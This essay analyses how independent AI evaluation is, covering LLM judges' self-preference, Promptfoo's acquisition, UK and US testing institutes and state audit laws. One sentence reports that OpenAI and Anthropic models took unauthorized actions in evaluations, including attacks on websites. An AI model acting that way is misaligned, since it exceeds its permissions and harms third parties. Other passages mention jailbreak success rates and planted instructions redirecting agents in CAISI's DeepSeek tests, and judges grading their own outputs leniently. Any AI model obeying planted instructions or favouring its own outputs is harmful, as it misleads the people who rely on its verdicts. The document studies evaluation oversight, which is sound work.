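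A judge's bias toward its own model also depends on whether it ranks answers or scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but gave them lower scores, presumably because it scored strictly in general. It could therefore favor its own model in a ranking but grade it harshly in a test with a fixed pass mark. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results show that judges favored their own answers more than other judges did, but not which answers were medically better.

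*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI judges favor other models from their own family. The study used four older model families with public weights (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge graded its own answers. Over 9,312 judgments, a family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in that family than from the other judges. A simpler measure had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better. With the answers held fixed, both had a bias of 7.6 points. The average across all four families was 6.7 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of one popular ranking.

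Judge models can favor their own output even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this by having models judge whether programs met yes-or-no tests whose true results were known. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the program was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. The ratio fell to between 7 and 15 when the programs compared were about equally hard to judge. Wrong passes were rare, since 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On a medical benchmark, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judge models did, after adjusting for its general strictness.

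Not every judge favors its own model family. In Pombal and colleagues' medical test, the Llama judges were more lenient toward other families than toward themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Familiar style is a likely cause of the bias, since the bias persists when names are hidden. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family much more easily, and that accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61 percent. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability, so the cause is unsettled. These experiments give no evidence that a company designed its model to favor its own products.

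The experiments covered medicine, code and general requests, but did not include tests for dangerous abilities. Still, the judge models scored their own answers especially leniently on criteria that describe a fault, such as giving harmful advice. This is worrying for safety evaluators because safety tests consist largely of such criteria.

### When a provider buys the test software

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws and unwanted behavior. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, confirmed the agreement in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* and wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the software, including teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. The deal was still subject to the usual closing conditions.

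The founders promised existing users that the software would remain open source and keep working with many providers' models, and that customer support would continue. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI pledged to keep the current license. Neither company's announcement gives an end date for these promises or names anyone who could enforce them.

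The larger change is for customers of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's tests into it, along with reports that help customers document their testing. A customer could then get the agent, the test and the record of the test from OpenAI. This might lead more businesses to test their agents, which would be a benefit, but it would also give OpenAI influence over how its own products are tested and who keeps the records.

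LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* reports a second purchase, in which Cisco bought the evaluation company Galileo in April 2026. LayerLens sells a competing service, and its account of the market is careless, counting four of six leading vendors as captive in one place and four as independent in another. Its claim about Galileo needs confirmation from the companies involved.

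OpenAI could bias Promptfoo in its own favor now that it has bought it, but users can check for this. They could run the last version from before the purchase and a current version on the same saved answers from OpenAI and its rivals. If OpenAI's pass rate rose relative to the others, they could look in the open code for the reason. They couldn't do this for parts of Frontier whose code OpenAI keeps private.

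### Safeguards and their costs

**Judges from several providers.** Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that accuracy stayed the same or improved. The judges' quality mattered more than their variety. The evaluator could also exclude judges from the developer's own family, though that would not prevent errors that all strong models share. Using five judges requires five times as many gradings and, unless the evaluator runs some of the judges itself, sending the answers to five companies. A developer that lets an evaluator read confidential transcripts is unlikely to want them on a rival's servers, so publicly available models run on the evaluator's own computers may be the only practical second opinion.

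Human spot checks can sensibly start with answers on which the AI judges disagree, but they should also include a random sample of answers on which the judges agree, since models can agree on a mistake. If 2 percent of the agreed grades are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. Checking that sample would take 50 hours of expert time, assuming 20 minutes per answer. People are not a perfect standard either. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained researchers comparing pairs of answers reached the same verdict on only 266 of 400.

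When a tool's code and grading instructions are public, outsiders can see how it turns an answer into a score. An open license also lets users continue with their own version if a new owner changes direction, but somebody has to maintain that version and keep adding new attacks. Outsiders can learn little about bias from the code if the tool sends every answer to a closed model for grading.

**Exportable logs.** An evaluator that can export complete logs can have others review them and is less tied to one supplier. To make later changes detectable, it can compute a digital fingerprint of each day's logs and give it to an outside party. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the logs but does not reveal their contents, so even a team working on a developer's computers could use one without exposing secrets. The fingerprint would not force the developer to hand over the logs later. Ghanem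 and Al-Bander warn that durable records can contain personal data, and suggest protecting only the records that a conclusion depends on.

An unaltered log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses from which the company running it had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. Such a record would mislead readers even with a valid signature. The protocol therefore requires each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it covered and what it left out.

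Moving a test to another host can reveal faults in the first host's tools or settings. Evaluators can do this with models whose weights are public, but they need the developer's help to move a closed model. Without that help, they can still regrade saved answers with a different judge or, where the task allows, with an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. Because such a program isn't a language model, it can't favor answers from related models, and it costs little to run. It works for code and for math problems with a definite answer, but not for deciding whether a chatbot's advice would help someone build a weapon.

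## Government testing institutes: public money, company access and political direction

Like METR, a government institute needs developers' help to test a closed model before release, though it doesn't depend on them for its payroll. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The White House could apparently stop the institute's tests even though it neither funded the institute nor took part in the testing.

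### Budgets and ministers

The British institute has about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. The government's autumn 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, as techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for an increase.

CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That article calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name. In 2024, METR received more in contributions than CAISI gets in a year. CAISI's budget leaves little money for months of expert red teaming or for licensing private evaluators, a duty some proposals would give it.

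Both institutes answer to ministers or their American equivalents. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. Jackson (2025) recalls in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* that the government once planned to turn the British institute into an "arm's length" body with more distance from ministers. Since a reorganization in 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has worked under more senior ministers who control spending and priorities, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*.

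Outsiders can't easily tell what the British institute has tested without publishing the results. Asked in a parliamentary question which developers had given the institute early access, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament's Business and Trade Committee has also had trouble getting a meeting. Its chair complained in a letter to the institute's director that a request made in July had gone unconfirmed until September, and that the institute had then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

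### Access by agreement

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026) and relies on voluntary agreements. Asked in a 2025 parliamentary question whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

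Developers benefit from giving the institute access. Its tests have found many weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This gives a company a practical reason to cooperate, even with an institute that might embarrass it. That reason is strongest when the company can fix a fault privately, and much weaker when a finding might delay a release.

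CAISI's access is also formally voluntary. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported voluntary work with the two institutes in October 2025. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up federal security reviews of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Journal reports that the order let developers choose whether to participate.

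An American developer nevertheless risks more by refusing the US government than by refusing the British one. That same month, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licenses before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on July 1, according to the University of Surrey. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded that the government was willing to use "extraordinary powers" to make developers comply, even though the government's order had said it did not create a licensing regime.

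### The block on British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to American organizations only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the British institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

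| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British testing |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute has already tested |
| September 22 | Anthropic and OpenAI release three more models |
| September 24 | Politico reports the White House request |
| October 11 | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed it |
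| October 12 | Narayan says the institute is testing the latest generation of models |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the date of the request. If Mythos 5.1 was withheld under the same policy, the block lasted at least 40 days. An American official told Politico that the US had followed this policy for "every new frontier model," which also suggests an earlier start.

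It is hard to say exactly which tests the block prevented. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. It is less certain whether the institute would otherwise have tested the three models released on September 22. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

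Washington said it made the request so that it could review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The concern is reasonable for a model that can find security holes, since defenders need time to repair them. This explanation also means that Washington was asking for a delay, not a permanent ban. GPT-6 Astra fits that reading, because American reviewers could have finished with it before the British started.

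But a delay can stop a pre-release test. Suppose a developer has a model ready 35 days before its planned launch, and the American review takes the full 30 days. The British institute would have five days left, enough for little more than automated tests. The developer could postpone the launch, but it would lose sales with each extra day.

British ministers credited the reversal to diplomacy. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The US government's reasons are much less clear. Trump's spokespeople did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the Telegraph's story, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

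Narayan gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon as an example of the models under test. That was weak evidence that the block had ended, because the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came in December, when the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute had tested a pre-release version. There is no equally clear public example for Anthropic.

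### Control from outside the evaluation

The White House held only one of the nine decision rights, access and time, and held it indirectly, through companies affected by its decisions. It had no say over the institute's methods, conclusions or budget, but an institute can't test a model without access to it.

More British money would not have helped, and a British law might not have either. A law could require even reluctant developers to submit any model they want to sell in Britain. But if Washington forbade the handover, a developer would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. The University of Surrey proposes that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other, which would deal more directly with Washington, the source of the problem.

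Such guarantees would depend on Washington's willingness to keep them. The European Union was offered access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days because of the export controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When Bloomberg asked whether Britain's restored access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

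The episode also meant that the British institute might hesitate to criticize an American developer, because doing so could now annoy the White House as well as the company. There is no public sign that the institute has softened a finding for this reason. In August, before the dispute, it had announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites. If it published a similarly unwelcome report about a company's conduct after October, that would be good evidence that the block had not made it more cautious.

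### Company money and credits in public research

Developers also contribute to government-run research programs. The British institute's Alignment Project funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. It began in July 2025 with backers that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing credits. OpenAI joined in early 2026 with about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the £27 million then in the fund.

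The institute runs grant selection. OpenAI said its money would not influence that selection and would let the project fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This timing protects that round, since a donor can't steer a choice that reviewers have already made. It protects later rounds less, because the people who write the next call for proposals know who gave to the last one. A good conflict rule would therefore keep donors' employees out of both the review panels and the choice of topics, and let grantees publish results about a donor's models without asking the donor.

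Britain's new National AI Biosecurity Initiative will depend on companies more heavily. techUK reports £165 million of public money for it, together with up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies gave the full amount, their share would be

200 ÷ (165 + 200) = about 55 percent

The percentage overstates what the companies give up, because credits are valued at the price the companies charge, which is more than the computing costs them to supply. It is a better measure of what researchers might lose. A laboratory that plans its work around £200 million of credits can't easily replace them, and it can presumably spend them only on the donors' own models. OpenAI and Anthropic models are among those whose biological risks most need study, so the program should keep enough cash to test them and their rivals' models if the credits stop.

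Some company contributions benefit the government as a whole. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* covers closer work with the institute and gives British scientists priority access to the company's research tools. The government's announcement also mentioned a possible "Gemini for Government" and a version of Gemini for teachers (UK government). Even if Google DeepMind never links these benefits to its test results, officials who want the tools have a reason to avoid a bitter dispute over a safety report. A government that buys a company's products has a similar reason.

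### What politicians ask the institutes to study

Ministers can change what an institute looks for without editing its reports. Britain set up its institute in 2023 with the stated aim of exploring all the risks of AI, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. A government press release said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Kyle said its work would not change.

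Both statements could be true if the staff had already been doing little on bias and the new remit made it harder to start. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* warned that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute worried instead about the institute's new partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory at a time when AI companies were moving into military work.

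CAISI's mandate changed more sharply. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute and gave it tasks that included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the new mandate as oriented around national security. Guarding against foreign regulation is an odd task for an evaluator, because foreign regulators would want evidence that American models are dangerous.

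In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for evaluating Chinese models, including whether they repeated the Communist Party's positions. In September, CAISI published its evaluation of three models from China's DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Lutnick used the release to warn against relying on foreign AI.

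His warning is a reason to examine the methods closely rather than reject the numbers. Weak safeguards matter to a business that deploys the model unmodified, but they make less difference against a determined attacker, who can retrain any model with public weights, Chinese or American, to remove its refusals. The results show how easily a trick works, but they don't show that DeepSeek weakened its models on purpose.

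A more basic limit of the political test is that it looked for only one government's narratives. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether American models repeat another government's misleading narratives. Because politicians had set the scope, CAISI could measure perfectly and still publish a one-sided picture. Adding questions on which American officials had misled the public would have been an easy way to answer doubts about motive.

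CAISI's reports on Chinese models are in one respect easier to trust than reports on unreleased American ones. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests. In related work, Britain's institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. This work shows that another government can check claims of this kind, though it doesn't confirm CAISI's findings because it covered newer models and a different question.

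CAISI also needs no permission to test and criticize Chinese models whose weights are public, but it depends on American developers for early access to their models. Even a completely fair institute in that position would probably publish its harshest findings about foreign companies and share many of its findings about domestic ones privately.

### Findings that reach the prime minister first

A government can also choose when to use an institute's findings. On November 29, 2026, the British institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risk of AI that improves itself without human involvement. The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee while calling for an international agreement on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon.

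The institute's results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out a day later. TRT Haber reported that Burnham had seen them before he spoke. Both models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and secure and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt.

The timing suited Burnham, who wanted support for his agreement, but the wording gives little sign that the institute exaggerated to help him. The institute wrote in its letter that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but the letter's authors described themselves as "highly uncertain," and Burnham read out that qualification (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). When it reported the December results,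 the institute also disclosed that the network had no human defenders and that the models ran without the public versions' safeguards.

Government agencies still emphasized different limits. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the tests, warned that they did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). Both statements can be true, but a minister could use them to support quite different political messages.

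Cases are harder to judge when a finding is inconvenient for the government. A prime minister who can ask for a letter to be published on a particular afternoon could also withhold one, and a government that wants a developer to build a data center in Britain might prefer to do so.

### How much public money solves

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented the British institute as a place where researchers could work without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. This is largely right about funding, since no developer can cut off the institute's budget after a harsh report, and its staff don't own the product they test. Public money also pays for shared tools such as Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, which other national institutes and private evaluators have adopted.

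Personal ties are harder to remove. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). After leaving office, Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had made numerous decisions as prime minister that affected the technology and AI sectors. Anthropic's later refusal to share Mythos 5.1 hardly suggests that the tie got the institute special treatment. The greater risk is that staff who are still testing models may want a much better-paid job at one of the developers.

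Byrne asked the government in 2026 whether it would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and major technology companies, after the resignation of Matt Clifford, who chaired the public research agency ARIA. A strict waiting period would reduce conflicts of interest but make recruitment harder, and staff already earn less than they could in industry. A narrower rule could bar staff from negotiating for a job with any company whose model they are testing, and require them to report any approach about a job.

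Public funding is therefore a good remedy for dependence on a developer's fee, but the developer and its government still control access, and public funding also gives influence to ministers, who have their own interest in the result. Two fairly simple changes would reduce the ministers' influence. Parliament could give the institute's director the right to publish findings without approval, subject to security redactions. The institute could also publish a dated list of every model evaluation it begins, after a delay if necessary.

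## State audit laws and the proposal for a pooled fund

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated the terms for their outside evaluators in private, but some American states have begun to put such terms into law. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September, California passed two laws on AI auditors but did not require developers to hire one. Both states let companies choose their own auditors and pay them directly.

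### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits from January 2028. It covers developers of the largest models if they and their affiliates together take in more than $500 million a year.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The framework has to explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, but the company sets the thresholds, so a developer could pass its audit by following a weak framework. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, roughly those where a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It would not cover a model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time.

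The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But it may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. If the auditor's findings were challenged later, it might have little evidence of its own to support them.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state attorney general can request the report, but the developer may redact that copy on the same grounds. Another clause, on public-records requests, implies that officials may hold an unredacted version, so it is unclear how much they will see.

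### Whether a paid auditor can be financially independent

The Illinois law bars an audit if either the auditor or the developer "has a financial interest in the other party," but it lets the developer pay the auditor as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. Kalkar and colleagues, in their paper on independent verification organizations (IVOs), summarize the law as requiring auditors to be "financially independent" of developers, a phrase that does not appear in its audit provisions.

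The law doesn't define "financial interest." The term could cover only shares, loans and similar stakes, or it could also cover other business between an auditor and the company it audits, such as Accenture's joint consulting practice with Anthropic. It can't cover every financial tie, because the law allows audit fees. Accenture could probably audit Anthropic under the narrow reading but might not be able to under the broad one, and the attorney general or a court may eventually have to choose between them.

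Even the broad reading would let the developer hire a different auditor the year after a harsh report. An auditor that takes a fee can come close to financial independence if the fee is fixed in advance, makes up a small part of its income and continues after unfavorable findings. Illinois guarantees only that the fee won't depend on the result.

The law also doesn't make any agency responsible for approving or disqualifying auditors. If a developer fails to get a proper audit, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. An auditor that wrote a dishonest report would face no penalty under this law.

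### California's designation and registry

California's SB 813 deals with auditors rather than developers. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for removing them.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
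| Duty to hire an auditor | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Payment by the company under review | Allowed, if it doesn't depend on the results | Allowed at "reasonable market rates," if it doesn't depend on the results |
| Ownership | No financial interest in either direction | No specific ban; the IVO must manage conflicts |
| Other business with the company | Not mentioned | Financial relationships must not affect the IVO's judgment |
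| Disclosure | Each audit report covers the conflicts of the people involved and how the auditor manages conflicts | Each IVO reports yearly on relevant changes to its funding and governance |
| Loss of status | No official status to lose | Possible for conflicts that impair independence, misrepresentation, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity |
| Who checks | Attorney general, who can penalize the developer | Government Operations Agency, which can act against the IVO |

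California's rules are better on enforcement because an IVO can be penalized for misconduct. They are weaker on ownership because the law requires an IVO to manage its conflicts of interest but does not bar it from owning shares in the company it assesses. The agency could add such a ban when it writes the detailed criteria.

The limit of "reasonable market rates" should prevent a developer from disguising a bribe as a generous fee, but it is less useful against fees that are too low. In Gujarat, the market rate for a pollution audit was well below the cost of doing one properly, because plants had no reason to pay for accuracy. Frontier AI also has so few specialists that it is hard to determine a normal market price.

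The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Auditors must register by 2029. Registration would let the state know who is auditing. Auditors who want official recognition of their expertise can also seek designation under SB 813.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a smaller pilot in Connecticut, enacted in May 2026 as part of HB 5222, that lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state risk standards. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favorable report more valuable and so increases the pressure on the evaluator. In California, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

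### European, federal and voluntary rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a stricter test of evaluators' independence than California's law. An independent external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. California's law has almost the same wording but omits "financial." An evaluator that got 90 percent of its income from one developer would have trouble passing the European test but might pass California's. The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

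The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would combine the strengths of the two state approaches. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Developers would therefore have to use evaluators that could lose their licenses. If a federal law of this kind passed with equivalent audit rules, Illinois could let developers comply with that law instead of its own.

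The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and has no test of the auditor's independence. Kalkar and colleagues treat it as self-regulation and warn that it could devalue independent verification.

### Who shaped the California bills

Fathom, an organization that promotes the IVO model, was the official sponsor of SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that backs it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists other supporters, including Omidyar Network, several advocacy groups and Eticas, a company that audits algorithms and could gain work from the law. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended.

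According to the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have made courts presume, in lawsuits over harm from a certified model, that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later draft dropped this presumption and created a commission to set safety standards.

The lobbying on record concerns that later draft. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry. TechNet objected to a higher standard for systems that "substantially exceed" the legal minimum. The final law has neither the commission nor the higher standard, so the opponents got much of what they wanted, though the record doesn't prove that their letters caused the changes.

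The final law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency will need the engineers' knowledge of the models, and rival companies may check each other's self-interest. But they won't do so where their interests align, such as on how easily an evaluator can publish unfavorable findings.

California bills have repeatedly lost their audit requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four bills whose earlier versions would have required independent audits: one on frontier models, one on health care and two on companion chatbots. Four business groups, including TechNet and the Chamber, had opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing lacked professional standards and that auditors needed certification. SB 813 begins to address that complaint but still does not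 require audits.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, which lets them choose and pay their auditors. In June 2026, Anthropic had also proposed a more demanding policy framework, with mandatory evaluation and government or pooled money to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise "generally not be restricted" in what they published. Three months later, Anthropic chose to pay Accenture directly, and by October it was reserving the right to approve new evaluators' reports.

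### Professional rules for auditors

Statutes usually leave the details of auditor independence to a profession, and AI auditing is only starting to become a profession. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't choose whichever auditor asks for the least. These rules would fill several gaps in the Illinois law. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, so it too comes partly from people who would work under the rules or who campaign for them.

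Kalkar and colleagues favor a rule from 2025 guidance by Conrad Stosz of Transluce and others, under which people should not help evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. The rule is clear and easy to check, but it would not cover someone waiting for a job offer from the company, a gap Bak-Coleman also found in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law has barred financial auditors since 2002 from selling many services to the companies they audit. That rule would disqualify an evaluator in Accenture's position much more clearly than the Illinois text does.

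*Frontier AI Auditing* also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an audit can establish. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organization. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor could be fully independent financially and still work at level 1, where a company might mislead it. An audit report should therefore state the assurance level as well as the source of the auditor's funding.

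### How the pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues want to stop companies from choosing the evaluators they pay. They compare the current arrangement to the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Under their plan, companies would still pay for evaluations, but the money would go through a fund.

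A law would require developers, and later businesses that use AI made by others, to pay a fee in advance. The fee would depend on the expected work, including how many model families a developer has, how much they change and how hard they are to assess. A fund administrator within the body that designates IVOs would collect the money. The administrator would have its own governance, with no seats for developers or evaluators. A public authority would approve its budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

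The administrator would then ask IVOs to bid for each evaluation. Each bid would be a plan setting out the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed. An allocation committee would discard technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several good bids remained, it could rotate the work or choose by competition. The company could object to the chosen IVO over a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it could not propose a friendlier one.

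The IVO would receive payment in stages, for instance after collecting data, delivering its evidence and submitting its report. The administrator would check that certified people had done the work and followed the plan. It would not see the findings, so it couldn't reward a favorable result. IVOs would also get no bonus for finding more faults.

If a company refused to hand over information, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If it disputed a finding, a panel of IVOs that had no part in the original work would review the finding, and a protected reserve would pay for the review. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto it. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

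The proposal includes versions of three of the four parts of the Gujarat reform: someone other than the company selects the evaluator, the fund pays the evaluator, and the oversight body checks a random sample of completed work. But those checks would mostly examine the evaluator's records, whereas the engineers in Gujarat took new measurements. Only evaluations repeated with money from the reserve would come close to the Gujarat checks.

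### A year of the fund in numbers

In this invented example, four developers owe fees for a year in which the fund expects 25 units of work. At $2.4 million per unit, A owes $24 million for 10 units, B $19.2 million for 8, C $12 million for 5 and D $4.8 million for 2, for a total of $60 million. Kalkar and colleagues propose five accounts but don't say how much each should get, so the amounts here are invented too.

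| Account | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | $36 million | 18 evaluations at an average of $2 million |
| Protected reserve | $9 million | Disputed findings, repeat tests and incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | $6 million | Training, reusable tests and grants to new IVOs |
| Public reporting | $1.8 million | Summaries of results across companies |
| Administration and oversight | $7.2 million | Contracts, security, appeals and financial audits |

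Three IVOs bid to evaluate D's new model. The cheapest asks for $1.2 million but has nobody who can do expert red teaming, so the committee discards its plan. The second asks for $2 million but evaluated D last year, so the committee rotates the work to the third, which asks for $2.2 million. The third IVO receives $660,000 after collecting its data, $880,000 on submitting its evidence and $660,000 on submitting its report.

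The IVO reports that D's safeguards fail against a common attack. D disputes this, and a panel spends $800,000 from the reserve to repeat the test. D's fee stays at $4.8 million whatever the panel decides, and the original IVO has already earned its money. If D had hired this IVO directly, D could have dropped it the next year.

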